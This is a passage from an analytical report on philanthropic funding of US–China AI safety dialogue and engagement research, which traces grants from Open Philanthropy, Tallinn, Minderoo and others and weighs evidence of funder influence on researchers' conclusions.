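Other donors give Carnegie far more. Grantable's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* lists 74 funders, including the Tavitian foundation, which gave $10 million in 2024. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation, has given the Endowment $16.7 million in 52 grants, according to OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Carnegie Corporation of New York*. The Endowment had net assets of $526 million in June 2024, ten times its annual spending.

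Carnegie's president therefore has little financial reason to worry about displeasing Open Philanthropy. The researcher who writes the papers might have more if the grant pays their salary, depending largely on what Carnegie would do if the grant ended. There may already have been a gap in funding, because the first grant's stated term ended around March 2024, thirteen months before the second grant. Sheehan was still at Carnegie when the second grant arrived, so Carnegie either found other money for him or made the first grant last longer than planned.

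### Money that passes through another charity

Many new groups start out under a fiscal sponsor, as the Safe AI Forum did under FAR.AI. The sponsor usually keeps a percentage of each grant. This arrangement is normal and lets people start work before finishing the paperwork, but it makes money harder to follow because the donor may list the project while the sponsor reports only its own total income.

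SFF lists Tallinn's 2024 grants to the Safe AI Forum under two names. The $580,000 is under "Safe AI Forum", with FAR.AI as the receiving charity. The $500,000 is under "International Dialogues on AI Safety" and went directly to the forum, whose formal name is the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute. A search for "Safe AI Forum" therefore finds only the $580,000. A search by receiving charity shows $963,000 for FAR.AI in that round, but only $383,000 of this was for FAR.AI's own work.

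Funding for the forum's first event is even harder to trace. According to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, FAR.AI developed the October 2023 dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who then founded the forum. All dated grants to the forum came later. Tallinn gave FAR.AI about $3.6 million in general support through SFF in 2023, and some of it may have paid for the meeting. If so, his share of the forum's funding since the beginning is higher than 40%. But general support can fund anything the charity does, and FAR.AI could equally have used another donor's money.

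The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, has received every SFF grant for the Oxford China Policy Lab. In 2026 BERI was the receiving charity for seven entries on the list, worth $3.0 million excluding matching pledges, and 46% of that was for the Lab. BERI's total alone doesn't show that nearly half the money was for research on China.

SFF lists $402,000 in 2023 for an AI governance and strategy team at Rethink Priorities, apparently the group that became IAPS. It then lists $183,000 in 2024 and $272,000 in 2025 for IAPS itself, still through Rethink Priorities. IAPS received its 2026 grant directly. Open Philanthropy also recommended $828,049 for IAPS's salaries and other running costs. Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz provided 74% of the listed money if one counts only grants in IAPS's own name and excludes pledges, or 60% if one also includes the 2023 grant to the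 earlier team. Only part of this money supports engagement research.

The same grant can also appear in two places. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Safe AI Forum, totaling $1,167,513, are listed on both its own website and Good Ventures', because Open Philanthropy recommended the grants and Good Ventures supplied the money. Counting both entries would raise Open Philanthropy's apparent share of the forum's funding from 43% to 60%.

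Sponsorship can also affect where a new group registers. AI Governance Exchange, a two-person project that wanted to connect Chinese and Western work on AI safety, chose to register in Singapore for neutrality. Its co-founder Yuanyuan Sun explained in *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding* that fiscal sponsorship would have meant registering in the United States. The project had raised nothing in the previous year, and its founders were living on savings. Its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors support small projects, sought $20,000 and raised $12,365, while the grant that the Safe AI Forum received through FAR.AI was 47 times that amount.

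One small appeal is too little evidence to establish why donors held back. They may have been deterred because the founders had a shorter record than the Safe AI Forum's and had not yet set up a legal entity. But the case suggests that concentration can persist without any funder wanting it, if American money is easiest to receive through a US legal entity. Manifund received $90,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2024, so even this alternative to the large funders has had some of their support.

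### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running of the AI dialogues is the main exception to the pattern. In April 2024 Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, a former US under-secretary of defence, wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that funding from the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo had allowed the two teams to meet regularly in neutral countries. This confirms the account in China Focus but does not establish whether the money also covers the Chinese team's costs. The dialogue has continued, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports fourteen rounds by June 2026, two more than China Focus did.

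Having different funders does not make the dialogue less dependent on them. At a public panel in January 2025, the participants described a series of meetings held in third countries, and online during the pandemic (transcript in Brookings 2025). According to the press report *‘No Harm to Citizens’*, Kahl said there that the talks "would not be possible without the support of the Minderoo Foundation". He may have exaggerated, since people tend to praise donors in public. If he meant it literally, the dialogue is at least as vulnerable as the Safe AI Forum to one foundation changing its plans.

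It is unclear how much Minderoo has paid for it. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, puts the foundation's giving at between $1 million and $1,999,999. The list doesn't include the purpose of each gift, and Minderoo may have also supported other work at Brookings. Packard is listed at between $250,000 and $499,999, which may have nothing to do with China or AI.

The list does not name Berggruen, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Moskovitz or Tallinn. This is only weak evidence that they gave nothing, because Brookings refuses anonymity to companies, corporate foundations and governments but considers requests from other donors. Twelve anonymous donors gave at least $100,000 each that year. Berggruen may have been one of them, or it may have stopped paying, or it may have paid for its part of the dialogue without going through Brookings.

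### Concordia AI

SFF's list of grants, which runs from 2019 to the 2026 round, includes none in Concordia AI's own name. The list does not rule out private gifts from Tallinn, support from FLI outside SFF's rounds, or money from Coefficient Giving or another foundation.

Grant lists are a poor guide to Concordia AI's income because, as a social enterprise, it can earn money from contracts for research, advice or events, which clients have no reason to record in a grant database. Neither SFF's list nor China Focus includes Concordia AI's turnover, donors or clients, so they cannot be used to calculate how concentrated its funding is or how much it depends on particular funders.

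The funding of Concordia AI's Western partners is easier to trace. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and Carnegie wrote the "global public good" paper with Concordia AI. Open Philanthropy has funded Sheehan's project at Carnegie, and Tallinn gave the Oxford group $311,000 through SFF in 2025. Neither grant record mentions the paper or Concordia AI, so it would be a guess to infer from these grants that safety-oriented philanthropies also fund Concordia AI.

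### Adding up the field

The Safe AI Forum, the Oxford China Policy Lab and Sheehan's project have together received about $6.1 million in listed grants, excluding matching pledges. Moskovitz, directly or through Open Philanthropy, was the main source of 57% of this funding. Tallinn gave 32%, Packard 7% and FLI 4%. Two donors therefore account for 88% of the total.

That percentage should not be applied to the whole field. Open Philanthropy and SFF publish their grants one by one, which makes these three recipients easy to study and also makes their funders look dominant. The calculation omits Minderoo's spending on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and everything Concordia AI earns. If, purely for illustration, Minderoo gave the dialogue $500,000 a year from 2022 to 2026, the combined share of Moskovitz and Tallinn would fall from 88% to 63%, and Minderoo would rank second with 29%, ahead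 of Tallinn. The evidence of concentration is therefore much stronger for the younger, specialised organisations than for engagement research as a whole.

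## What funders and the researchers they fund say about influence

Grant records rarely include a foundation's reasons for rejecting an applicant, and they cannot show whether a researcher dropped a criticism in the hope of another grant. Several insiders have written publicly about both, though most wrote about AI safety in general and hardly mentioned China. They also had personal interests at stake, since current grantees have reasons to keep quiet and rejected applicants have reasons to complain. Neither group is a representative sample. Their most useful statements are those that went against their own interests or that an outsider can check.

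### What the funders say they want

Around the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* set out the aims of its early grants. Its model of success was a task force on Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. The task force's members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced a law under which the United States helped former Soviet states dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy added in a footnote that the example should not be read as a call for aggressive arms control on AI.

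Open Philanthropy also wanted to influence AI policy. Besides research, it funded what it called "practice and influence", meaning work to get companies and governments to adopt good ideas. A grantee who briefs officials is therefore doing what the funder openly hoped for.

The stated goals did not include engagement with China. The closest goal was to improve the advice governments receive on "great power technology competition", through grants to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center. Such advice could favour export controls as easily as dialogue. The account also lists 37 grants by recipient, and no entry mentions China.

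Open Philanthropy also explained why it was wary of backing particular policies. A grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers that to 20. Dialogue with China could carry this risk, because it might prevent an accident but might also help a rival catch up. A funder that reasons this way should want to hear from sceptics before funding more dialogue.

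Good Ventures' short descriptions of its later grants to the Safe AI Forum and Carnegie do not name engagement as a goal either. But the forum is best known for its dialogues, so Good Ventures presumably thinks they are worth having. Packard's grants were specifically for those dialogues.

Astralis Foundation, a newer funder, is more explicit. Its autumn 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. One of the call's headings was "Helping the great powers coordinate."

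The clearest statement about China from a senior grantmaker favours restriction. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, included the American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among his examples of concrete progress on the worst AI risks. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the funder, replied that the controls seemed to be one of the causes of an escalating arms race with China. Muehlhauser was giving a personal view, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that his employer simply wanted accommodation with Beijing.

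### What a grant or a refusal reveals

Muehlhauser wanted to correct what he considered common misconceptions. Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it saw, he wrote, for so many different reasons that people could not infer the reason from a refusal, and most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He also wrote that a grant did not mean the funder agreed with everything the recipient did. Some grantees advocated nearly opposite policies, and hundreds of the people it had funded disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risk.

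If he is right, nobody can infer the funder's view of China from one grant. A large set of decisions would be more informative, but outsiders see only the grants, not the rejections. Rejected applicants are left to guess at the reasons. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She may be wrong, but she cannot see the other applications, and the funder's general denial does not address her case.

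Muehlhauser had written in a post that his team recommended right-of-centre policy projects to several funders, but he did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. A commenter replied that such an important funder should be open about any kind of work it would not support, so that other donors could fund it. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and far narrower than critics had alleged.

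Muehlhauser's admission is some of the best testimony available, because he had little to gain from it. It shows that the main donor, Good Ventures, had political limits that applicants could not have learned from its published aims. If conservative analysts are more often sceptical of engagement, those limits would leave fewer sceptics among the grantees, even if Good Ventures had no view on China. The effect could be small, since suspicion of China is common in both American parties.

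Muehlhauser also said there was enough money for right-of-centre projects but too few good ones to fund. Habryka thought the team rarely met the people who could run such projects, partly because of its own earlier choices. Either explanation would produce the same gap in right-of-centre grants in the records.

### Claims of pressure and self-censorship

Before the 2024 presidential election, Habryka had made a broader accusation, writing that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass it or Moskovitz and never stated these constraints openly. Grantees who did not infer and follow them, he said, would get less and less money, or none. He was talking about controversial opinions, party politics and, to a lesser degree, criticism of AI companies, and he did not claim that anyone had lost money over China. He considered criticising Anthropic only "slightly risky".

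Habryka has an interest in the matter. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which he says could not get money from Open Philanthropy, and which now operates Lightcone Commons, a platform that competes to guide donors' giving. He also acknowledged his uncertainty and described part of his account as speculation about behaviour that people had reason to disguise.

Habryka thought that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, probably could no longer get a grant from Open Philanthropy, though he was quite unsure. But according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), the funder awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. Either Habryka had misjudged the funder or its priorities had changed. If someone so well connected could not predict its decisions, an ordinary grantee might avoid subjects that would not have put their funding at risk.

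Another commenter was more sympathetic to the funder's political caution but described similar pressure. He wrote that people close to Open Philanthropy were expected to check with others before they spoke or acted, and that the funder had tried to restrain some efforts to warn policymakers about AI. He allowed that this might sometimes have prevented harm. He was replying to Habryka's account, so his comment is not fully independent support for it.

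Muehlhauser responded to the claim about AI companies with a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised those companies. After a reader questioned some of the names, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication where two of the critics worked. The remaining examples show that grantees could criticise AI companies in public, but not how many others decided not to.

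Colleagues can also discourage dissent. One participant in these discussions described massive social pressure within effective altruism to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Another sceptic had not felt censored but thought people had largely ignored his arguments. An analyst who considers dialogue with China useless might get the same treatment from specialists who organise dialogues, and might move to another subject even if no one had threatened a grant.

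Bias can be hard to distinguish from judgement, even when people speak openly. Braun (2026) complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that jobs and funding in AI safety discouraged ambitious research. Another researcher replied that one ambitious line of work had probably harmed the field, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. Similarly, a funder that rejects a sceptical study of engagement could be avoiding an unwelcome answer or turning down a weak proposal.

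Employers may also see insiders' accounts before the public does. In his farewell post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) disclosed that he had shown it to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. This courtesy is common and does not mean that either employer changed anything. But confidential interviews, like those Egeland and Pelopidas held with nuclear analysts, would be better evidence of self-censorship than anything people are willing to post under their own names.

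### A small circle of grantmakers

Campos and Schiff study the wider field these funders and researchers belong to in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They trace its culture to transhumanism, online "rationalist" communities and effective altruism. They describe Open Philanthropy as the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023, and argue that this money let it spread its strategic preferences and ideology. They also warn that reliance on a few rich donors makes the field fragile, and that friendships with people at AI companies could discourage funders from supporting work hostile to those companies.

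Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but they also describe bitter disagreements among its members, some of whom want to work with the leading AI companies while others want to stop them. Muehlhauser and Habryka agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic but disagreed about export controls. People who share a fear of catastrophe can therefore favor different policies on China, though the fear may affect which policy arguments they find interesting.

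A more serious problem is the lack of feedback, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented. Grantmakers instead use indirect signs of progress, which depend on what they already believe. Someone who thinks that contact between scientists reduces risk may count a well-attended meeting in Shanghai as a success, while a sceptic may see only the cost. The chapter draws on published sources, and its authors call for interviews and historical research on such questions.

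Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide direct grants for AI safety, and expects them to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon. At $1 billion, they would average $17 million to $33 million each. Presumably only a few of these grantmakers know enough about China to assess a proposal on it, so one person's doubts could matter a great deal.

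Besides choosing between applications, grantmakers also advise grantees on strategy, suggest candidates for important jobs and bring grantees together to discuss policy priorities. They increasingly start projects themselves. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of the funder's AI governance team sought recruiters to find people who could fill gaps the team had identified. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed one request for proposals because it needed the staff for this more active approach.

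This goes further than the selection effect, because the funder chooses the problem before finding someone to work on it. That can be useful if the problem is important and nobody else has noticed it. But the founder of an organisation created, for example, to improve crisis communication with China would find it awkward to report that better communication made no difference.

The circulation of staff has also drawn criticism in AI evaluation, a neighbouring field. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent testing of AI systems, and found the same names recurring across several of them. The head of one member, for instance, had previously advised OpenAI, run an AI programme at the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and worked at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.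 Careers in engagement research overlap similarly, and some include time at the same Georgetown centre.

### Donors with AI wealth

The field may soon have many more donors. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion. Transformer had estimated it at $37.8 billion in March. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of their money has reached charities yet.

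Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. A widely cited model assumes $370 billion in charitable assets and a 10% annual payout, or $37 billion a year. Most of this would probably go to other causes, but if one-thousandth went to US–China engagement research, the field would receive $37 million a year, about six times all the listed grants to the Safe AI Forum, the Oxford China Policy Lab and Sheehan's project combined.

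Whether more donors would make the research more independent depends on who chooses the grantees. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged holding a "concentrated share" of AI safety funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But Coefficient Giving also invites wealthy donors to contribute to its funds and advises dozens of other AI safety funders. If new donors follow its advice, grant records will show more diverse funding as Moskovitz's share falls, but the same few people will still decide who receives the money.

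Donors can also use Lightcone Commons to share the cost of a project while keeping control of their own money and choosing whether to rely on its evaluators. Those evaluators would add an independent judgement if their contacts and views on China differed from those of existing funders. Otherwise, Lightcone Commons might only give donors a second way to fund the same grantees.

The new money also carries a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI. If so, the Safe AI Forum's two largest listed donors could have to cut back at the same time, and its funding is less secure than the earlier figure of 2.7 equal donors suggests. Adding Anthropic shareholders as donors would not help much in a crash.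 Minderoo's mining fortune might protect it better than several new donors from Silicon Valley.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that the organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", TNW reported. Some potential recipients are cautious about money linked to AI companies. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Engagement researchers would face a different conflict of interest. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so its shareholders could gain from restrictions on those rivals and lose from an agreement that slowed everyone down. Donors who hold its shares would therefore often have a financial interest in restriction over engagement, though they may well put safety before their investments.

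## Whether conclusions follow the funder

Grantees' accounts of pressure are hard to verify, but anyone can read what they publish. If funders determined what researchers concluded about China, organisations with the same funder would agree more often than organisations with different funders, and researchers would seldom publish findings that made engagement look less useful. The published work fits these predictions poorly, though some of the counterexamples are weaker than they look.

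### The same funders, different conclusions

Moskovitz and Tallinn have funded work on competing with China as well as work on talking to it. The table shows their grants, excluding matching pledges, to four organisations that advise Washington on technology and security. The figures for Tallinn and for Moskovitz's 2026 gift come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

| Recipient | Source of money | Years | Amount |
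|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | 2019–2021 | $101,920,000 |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | 2023–2025 | $32,000,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Tallinn | 2025 | $1,000,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Tallinn | 2023–2026 | $1,738,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Moskovitz | 2026 | $785,000 |
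| Center for AI Safety, for work relevant to export controls | Tallinn | 2024 | $300,000 |

Open Philanthropy paid $55 million to launch CSET in January 2019. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder said that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and it feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly would make accidents and arms races more likely.

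The charge that CSET is hawkish fits Saif Khan's December 2019 brief, which recommended export controls on the equipment China would need to make its own advanced chips. But the same month, his colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania published a CSET brief recommending pragmatic engagement with China and Russia on AI safety.

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than Carnegie did. CSET expected the last of the three grants to fund it through 2025, so the three grants average about $14.6 million a year over seven years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a one-year grant to CSET of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2% of that average. CSET's staff still made quite different recommendations about China, which suggests that dependence alone does not determine what researchers write.

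Open Philanthropy also supported CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, after he became president of RAND. According to Open Philanthropy, it gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion and another $10.5 million that October, part of which he used for a new research centre on China. Four more gifts brought the total to $32 million. One of them, for $6 million, went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, but Open Philanthropy does not say for which projects. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* shows that the China centre also received part of a $2.5 million gift in May 2025.

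Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, argued in 2025 that computing power was America's main advantage over China in AI and that export controls helped to preserve it. According to the Quincy Institute's figures, the US government gives RAND close to $300 million a year, so RAND as a whole could easily do without Open Philanthropy's funding.

A gift that the president can spend as he likes gives the donor little say over individual papers. But Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well. It wrote in 2019 that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good, and that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left. It gave CSET another $38.9 million in August 2021, after he had moved to the White House. Any selection effect would work through this kind of trust, because a donor can leave the conclusions to someone whose judgement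 it trusts this much.

The Foundation for American Innovation, formerly the Lincoln Network, is a right-of-centre think tank whose chief economist, Samuel Hammond, has argued for keeping advanced American chips out of China. Moskovitz's grant to it is surprising because Good Ventures had avoided some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Those limits may have changed or may never have covered this think tank, or Moskovitz may be willing to fund things through SFF that he would not fund through Good Ventures.

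Tallinn gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. SFF's description does not specify whether the research should favour tighter controls. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed strict tracking of AI chips and argued that rival states could use threats of sabotage to deter one another from seizing AI dominance. In 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and leading Chinese academics signed it.

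Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and RAND total about 61 times its listed grants to the Safe AI Forum and Sheehan's project. This ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, because CSET and RAND spend much of the money on subjects other than China and a dialogue costs less than a think tank. Even so, the grants are strong evidence against the claim that these funders pay only for people who want accommodation with Beijing.

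They are weaker evidence that grantees can conclude whatever they like, since Open Philanthropy may have welcomed both kinds of advice. Muehlhauser, who handled the grant that launched CSET, later counted export controls as progress. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can favour controls because they give the leading country more time to make its systems safe, and favour talks because they make a reckless race less likely. Tallinn also gave about $2.7 million in a 2024 SFF round for "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would limit how a chip can be used. Governments could use them to enforce export controls or to verify a treaty with China.

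Hawks and engagers who receive grants may therefore still share a premise about catastrophic risk. A harder test of the funders' tolerance for dissent would be a grantee who thought the risk was remote and concluded that neither chip controls nor safety dialogues were justified. Muehlhauser mentioned dissenting grantees but did not say how many of them studied China.

### Different funders, similar conclusions

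Safety-oriented philanthropies have provided most of the Safe AI Forum's listed funding, so its recommendations are a useful starting point. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author works at the forum, compares 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. It recommends official talks on testing AI models for abilities that threaten national security, and on keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors. It also proposes separate discussions on technical standards for commercial products.

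People in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which Berggruen and Minderoo funded, have reached similar views. Edelman told Brookings in July 2026 that both countries worried about non-state actors using AI for biological or cyber attacks. Hass thought the threat to critical infrastructure was the most pressing subject for official talks. The overlap is some evidence that people can arrive at this agenda without money from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

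It is not evidence that they arrived there without a funder's influence. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, gave welcoming remarks at the two teams' public event in January 2025, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Donors often do this, and it reveals nothing about the content of the talks. But a foundation with no special interest in AI catastrophe may still want the dialogue it pays for to succeed.

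A third dialogue has made the most detailed recommendations. The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund hold talks on the digital economy. Their delegates met in Beijing in October 2025 and produced a joint text, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). They called for government talks on AI safety that would focus on compatible testing methods, which they considered more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. They also wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on "loss of control", and both countries to promote red lines for AI through the United Nations and elsewhere.

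A safety-oriented philanthropy might have written much of this, but not all of it. The delegates wanted Washington to replace broad restrictions on chips with permits for uses that did not affect national security. They also proposed a process for taking companies off control lists, and pilot programmes for Chinese robots in American factories. Siddiqui and colleagues made no such recommendations, and found only weak overlap between the two countries on "input controls", which include restrictions on computing power.

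The National Committee's delegates included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and a senior executive of an American technology trade group. Both industries could gain from looser controls, so the differences may reflect the participants more than the funder. The text does not name a funder, which makes this dialogue a weaker comparison than the Brookings one. The money could have come from a safety-oriented philanthropy, from companies or from neither.

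The Brookings and National Committee dialogues also share a participant. Xiao Qian, Edelman's Chinese counterpart, was a delegate in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argued that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Two months earlier, Edelman had described their dialogue as resting on mutual interest, not mutual trust. They may have learned this from each other over seven years of meetings, which is a purpose of such meetings, so their statements should not count as two independent judgements.

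People who attend dialogues also have reasons to recommend more of them, whoever pays, and anyone who thought the meetings pointless would probably have stopped attending. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reports that its delegates advised both governments to preserve and increase the current level of Track II dialogue, and that the organisers share such agreements with agencies in both capitals. When participants in dialogues with different funders agree that dialogue works, their agreement is therefore poor evidence that it does, though it makes a single funder's influence a less complete explanation for their shared view.

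### Findings that supporters of engagement might not want

Some researchers in this field have published findings that could discourage a funder. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which they call the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But after conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, the researchers concluded that it was "more of a coalition" to represent China abroad and advise the government.

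The association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. It also did not seem set up to test advanced models, although some of its members did. Its website was apparently only in English. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. These findings would have disappointed a funder hoping for a Chinese partner that could test models alongside Western institutes.

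The study is indirectly connected to safety-oriented money. Guest worked at IAPS, which Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had funded. Open Philanthropy had also made its second grant for Sheehan's project at Carnegie two months before the study appeared. That grant may not have paid for any of the study. If it did, the authors still published doubts about an institution that engagement researchers wanted to work with.

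Their interpretation was more positive than these findings might suggest, calling the association's emergence a "pivotal moment" and a "significant victory" for Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks. This could be the sort of gap between results and conclusions that Lundh and colleagues found in company-sponsored medical studies. It could also be a sound judgement, since persuading the Chinese government to back any body concerned with catastrophic risk may have been difficult.

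IAPS has also published warnings about dialogues themselves. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, wrote that a badly run dialogue could do more harm than good, and described three ways this might happen:

- Participants might leave more excited about powerful AI, or more worried about losing a race to build it, than about safety.
- Outsiders might accuse participants of improperly dealing with an adversary, which would damage the careers and influence of people who care about safety.
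- Participants might reveal technical insights that help others to build more powerful systems. This could speed up the most advanced work and spread dangerous abilities to more actors.

They also warned that Chinese participants would on average have closer government ties than Americans, which might limit what they could say. They advised organisers to look for non-partisan funding so that nobody would think a dialogue favoured either country. A non-partisan donor could still want the participants to take catastrophic risk seriously.

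These are substantial criticisms, and an opponent of engagement could use most of them. But the guide was meant to make dialogues more effective, and it gives advice on avoiding each harm. The three authors did not estimate how often dialogues had leaked useful knowledge, or compare a dialogue with spending the same money on something else. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* similarly warns that talks might spread know-how or reveal how advanced a country's AI is, then lists subjects that participants could discuss with little risk of either. A funder committed to dialogue would probably welcome this kind of criticism, because it makes the programme safer.

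IAPS also published *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, a paper on modernising the Bureau of Industry and Security. An organisation can therefore advise on both dialogue and export enforcement, and its work need not please only one side. It would be better evidence of independence if a grantee recommended that its funder stop paying for a dialogue, or if a funder renewed a grant after such a recommendation.

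### Shared people and shared sources

Fynn Heide, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, was at GovAI when he co-wrote the IAPS guide. The guide appeared in the same month as the Ditchley Park dialogue, which he had helped to develop. He knew the practical problems first-hand, but he also had a stake in people thinking they could be solved. A funder's influence isn't needed to explain why IAPS's advice resembles the forum's practice, because Heide worked on both.

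Co-authorship and informal review create further links. Guest wrote the dialogue guide with Heide and the Carnegie study with Singer and Elmgren. Siddiqui and colleagues thanked Guest, Singer and Elmgren for comments on drafts, as well as Conor McGurk, the Safe AI Forum's other co-founder, and Kayla Blomquist of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Two of the paper's co-authors worked at GovAI. Siddiqui and colleagues noted that naming these people did not imply their endorsement. Experts on a small subject have few colleagues to ask for comments, but circulating a draft among them will not reveal a problem that they all overlook.

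These links extend to the organisations that favour restriction. Heim worked at GovAI before RAND. Helen Toner was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI research affiliate, before becoming CSET's first director of strategy. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted CSET's system for classifying AI policies. People with similar careers have thus ended up on both sides of the argument about China, so shared careers cannot fully explain agreement either.

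Shared evidence may be more important. Siddiqui and colleagues took their government documents from two sources, an online policy database and Concordia AI's 2023 report *State of AI Safety in China*. IAPS cites the same report in its brief on dialogue topics, along with the Safe AI Forum's work and an article by Heide. Readers can check the documents that Concordia AI quotes, but they would find it much harder to notice any that it left out. If the report made Chinese institutions look more concerned about safety than they were, both papers could repeat the error, and a reader might take one as confirmation of the other.

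The Carnegie study is less exposed to this problem because its authors did their own interviews and read Chinese sources themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues also read the original documents in both languages, so they relied on Concordia AI mainly to find them.

Their choice of question could matter as much as their choice of sources. They were looking for promising subjects for dialogue, so they discussed areas of strong and moderate agreement in detail and covered the weak ones only in a summary table. Six of the twenty categories in that table show weak agreement, including privacy, liability and risk assessments. They acknowledged that common ground on a subject does not make it the most valuable one to discuss. Someone looking for obstacles to cooperation could write a much more pessimistic paper using the same 44 documents and the same classifications.

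### How to test for a funder's influence

A convincing study would begin with a defined sample, such as every English-language report from 2022 to 2026 that makes a recommendation on AI policy towards China. The sample would include reports from organisations funded by governments, companies and other philanthropies, and the researchers would publish their inclusion rules before reading the reports. Otherwise they could make a funder look unbiased by choosing hawkish grantees, or biased by choosing grantees enthusiastic about engagement.

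An assistant would then remove the names of authors, institutions and funders. Two coders, working independently, would score each report's support for dialogue, support for export controls and belief in catastrophic risk. Each would get its own score, because a single scale from "dove" to "hawk" could hide that a funder's grantees disagree about China but share a premise about AI. The coders would also score findings separately from recommendations.

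The study should report how well the coders agreed. Siddiqui and colleagues had two authors independently judge each case of overlap and discuss their disagreements, but they did not calculate a formal measure of reliability. A common one is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

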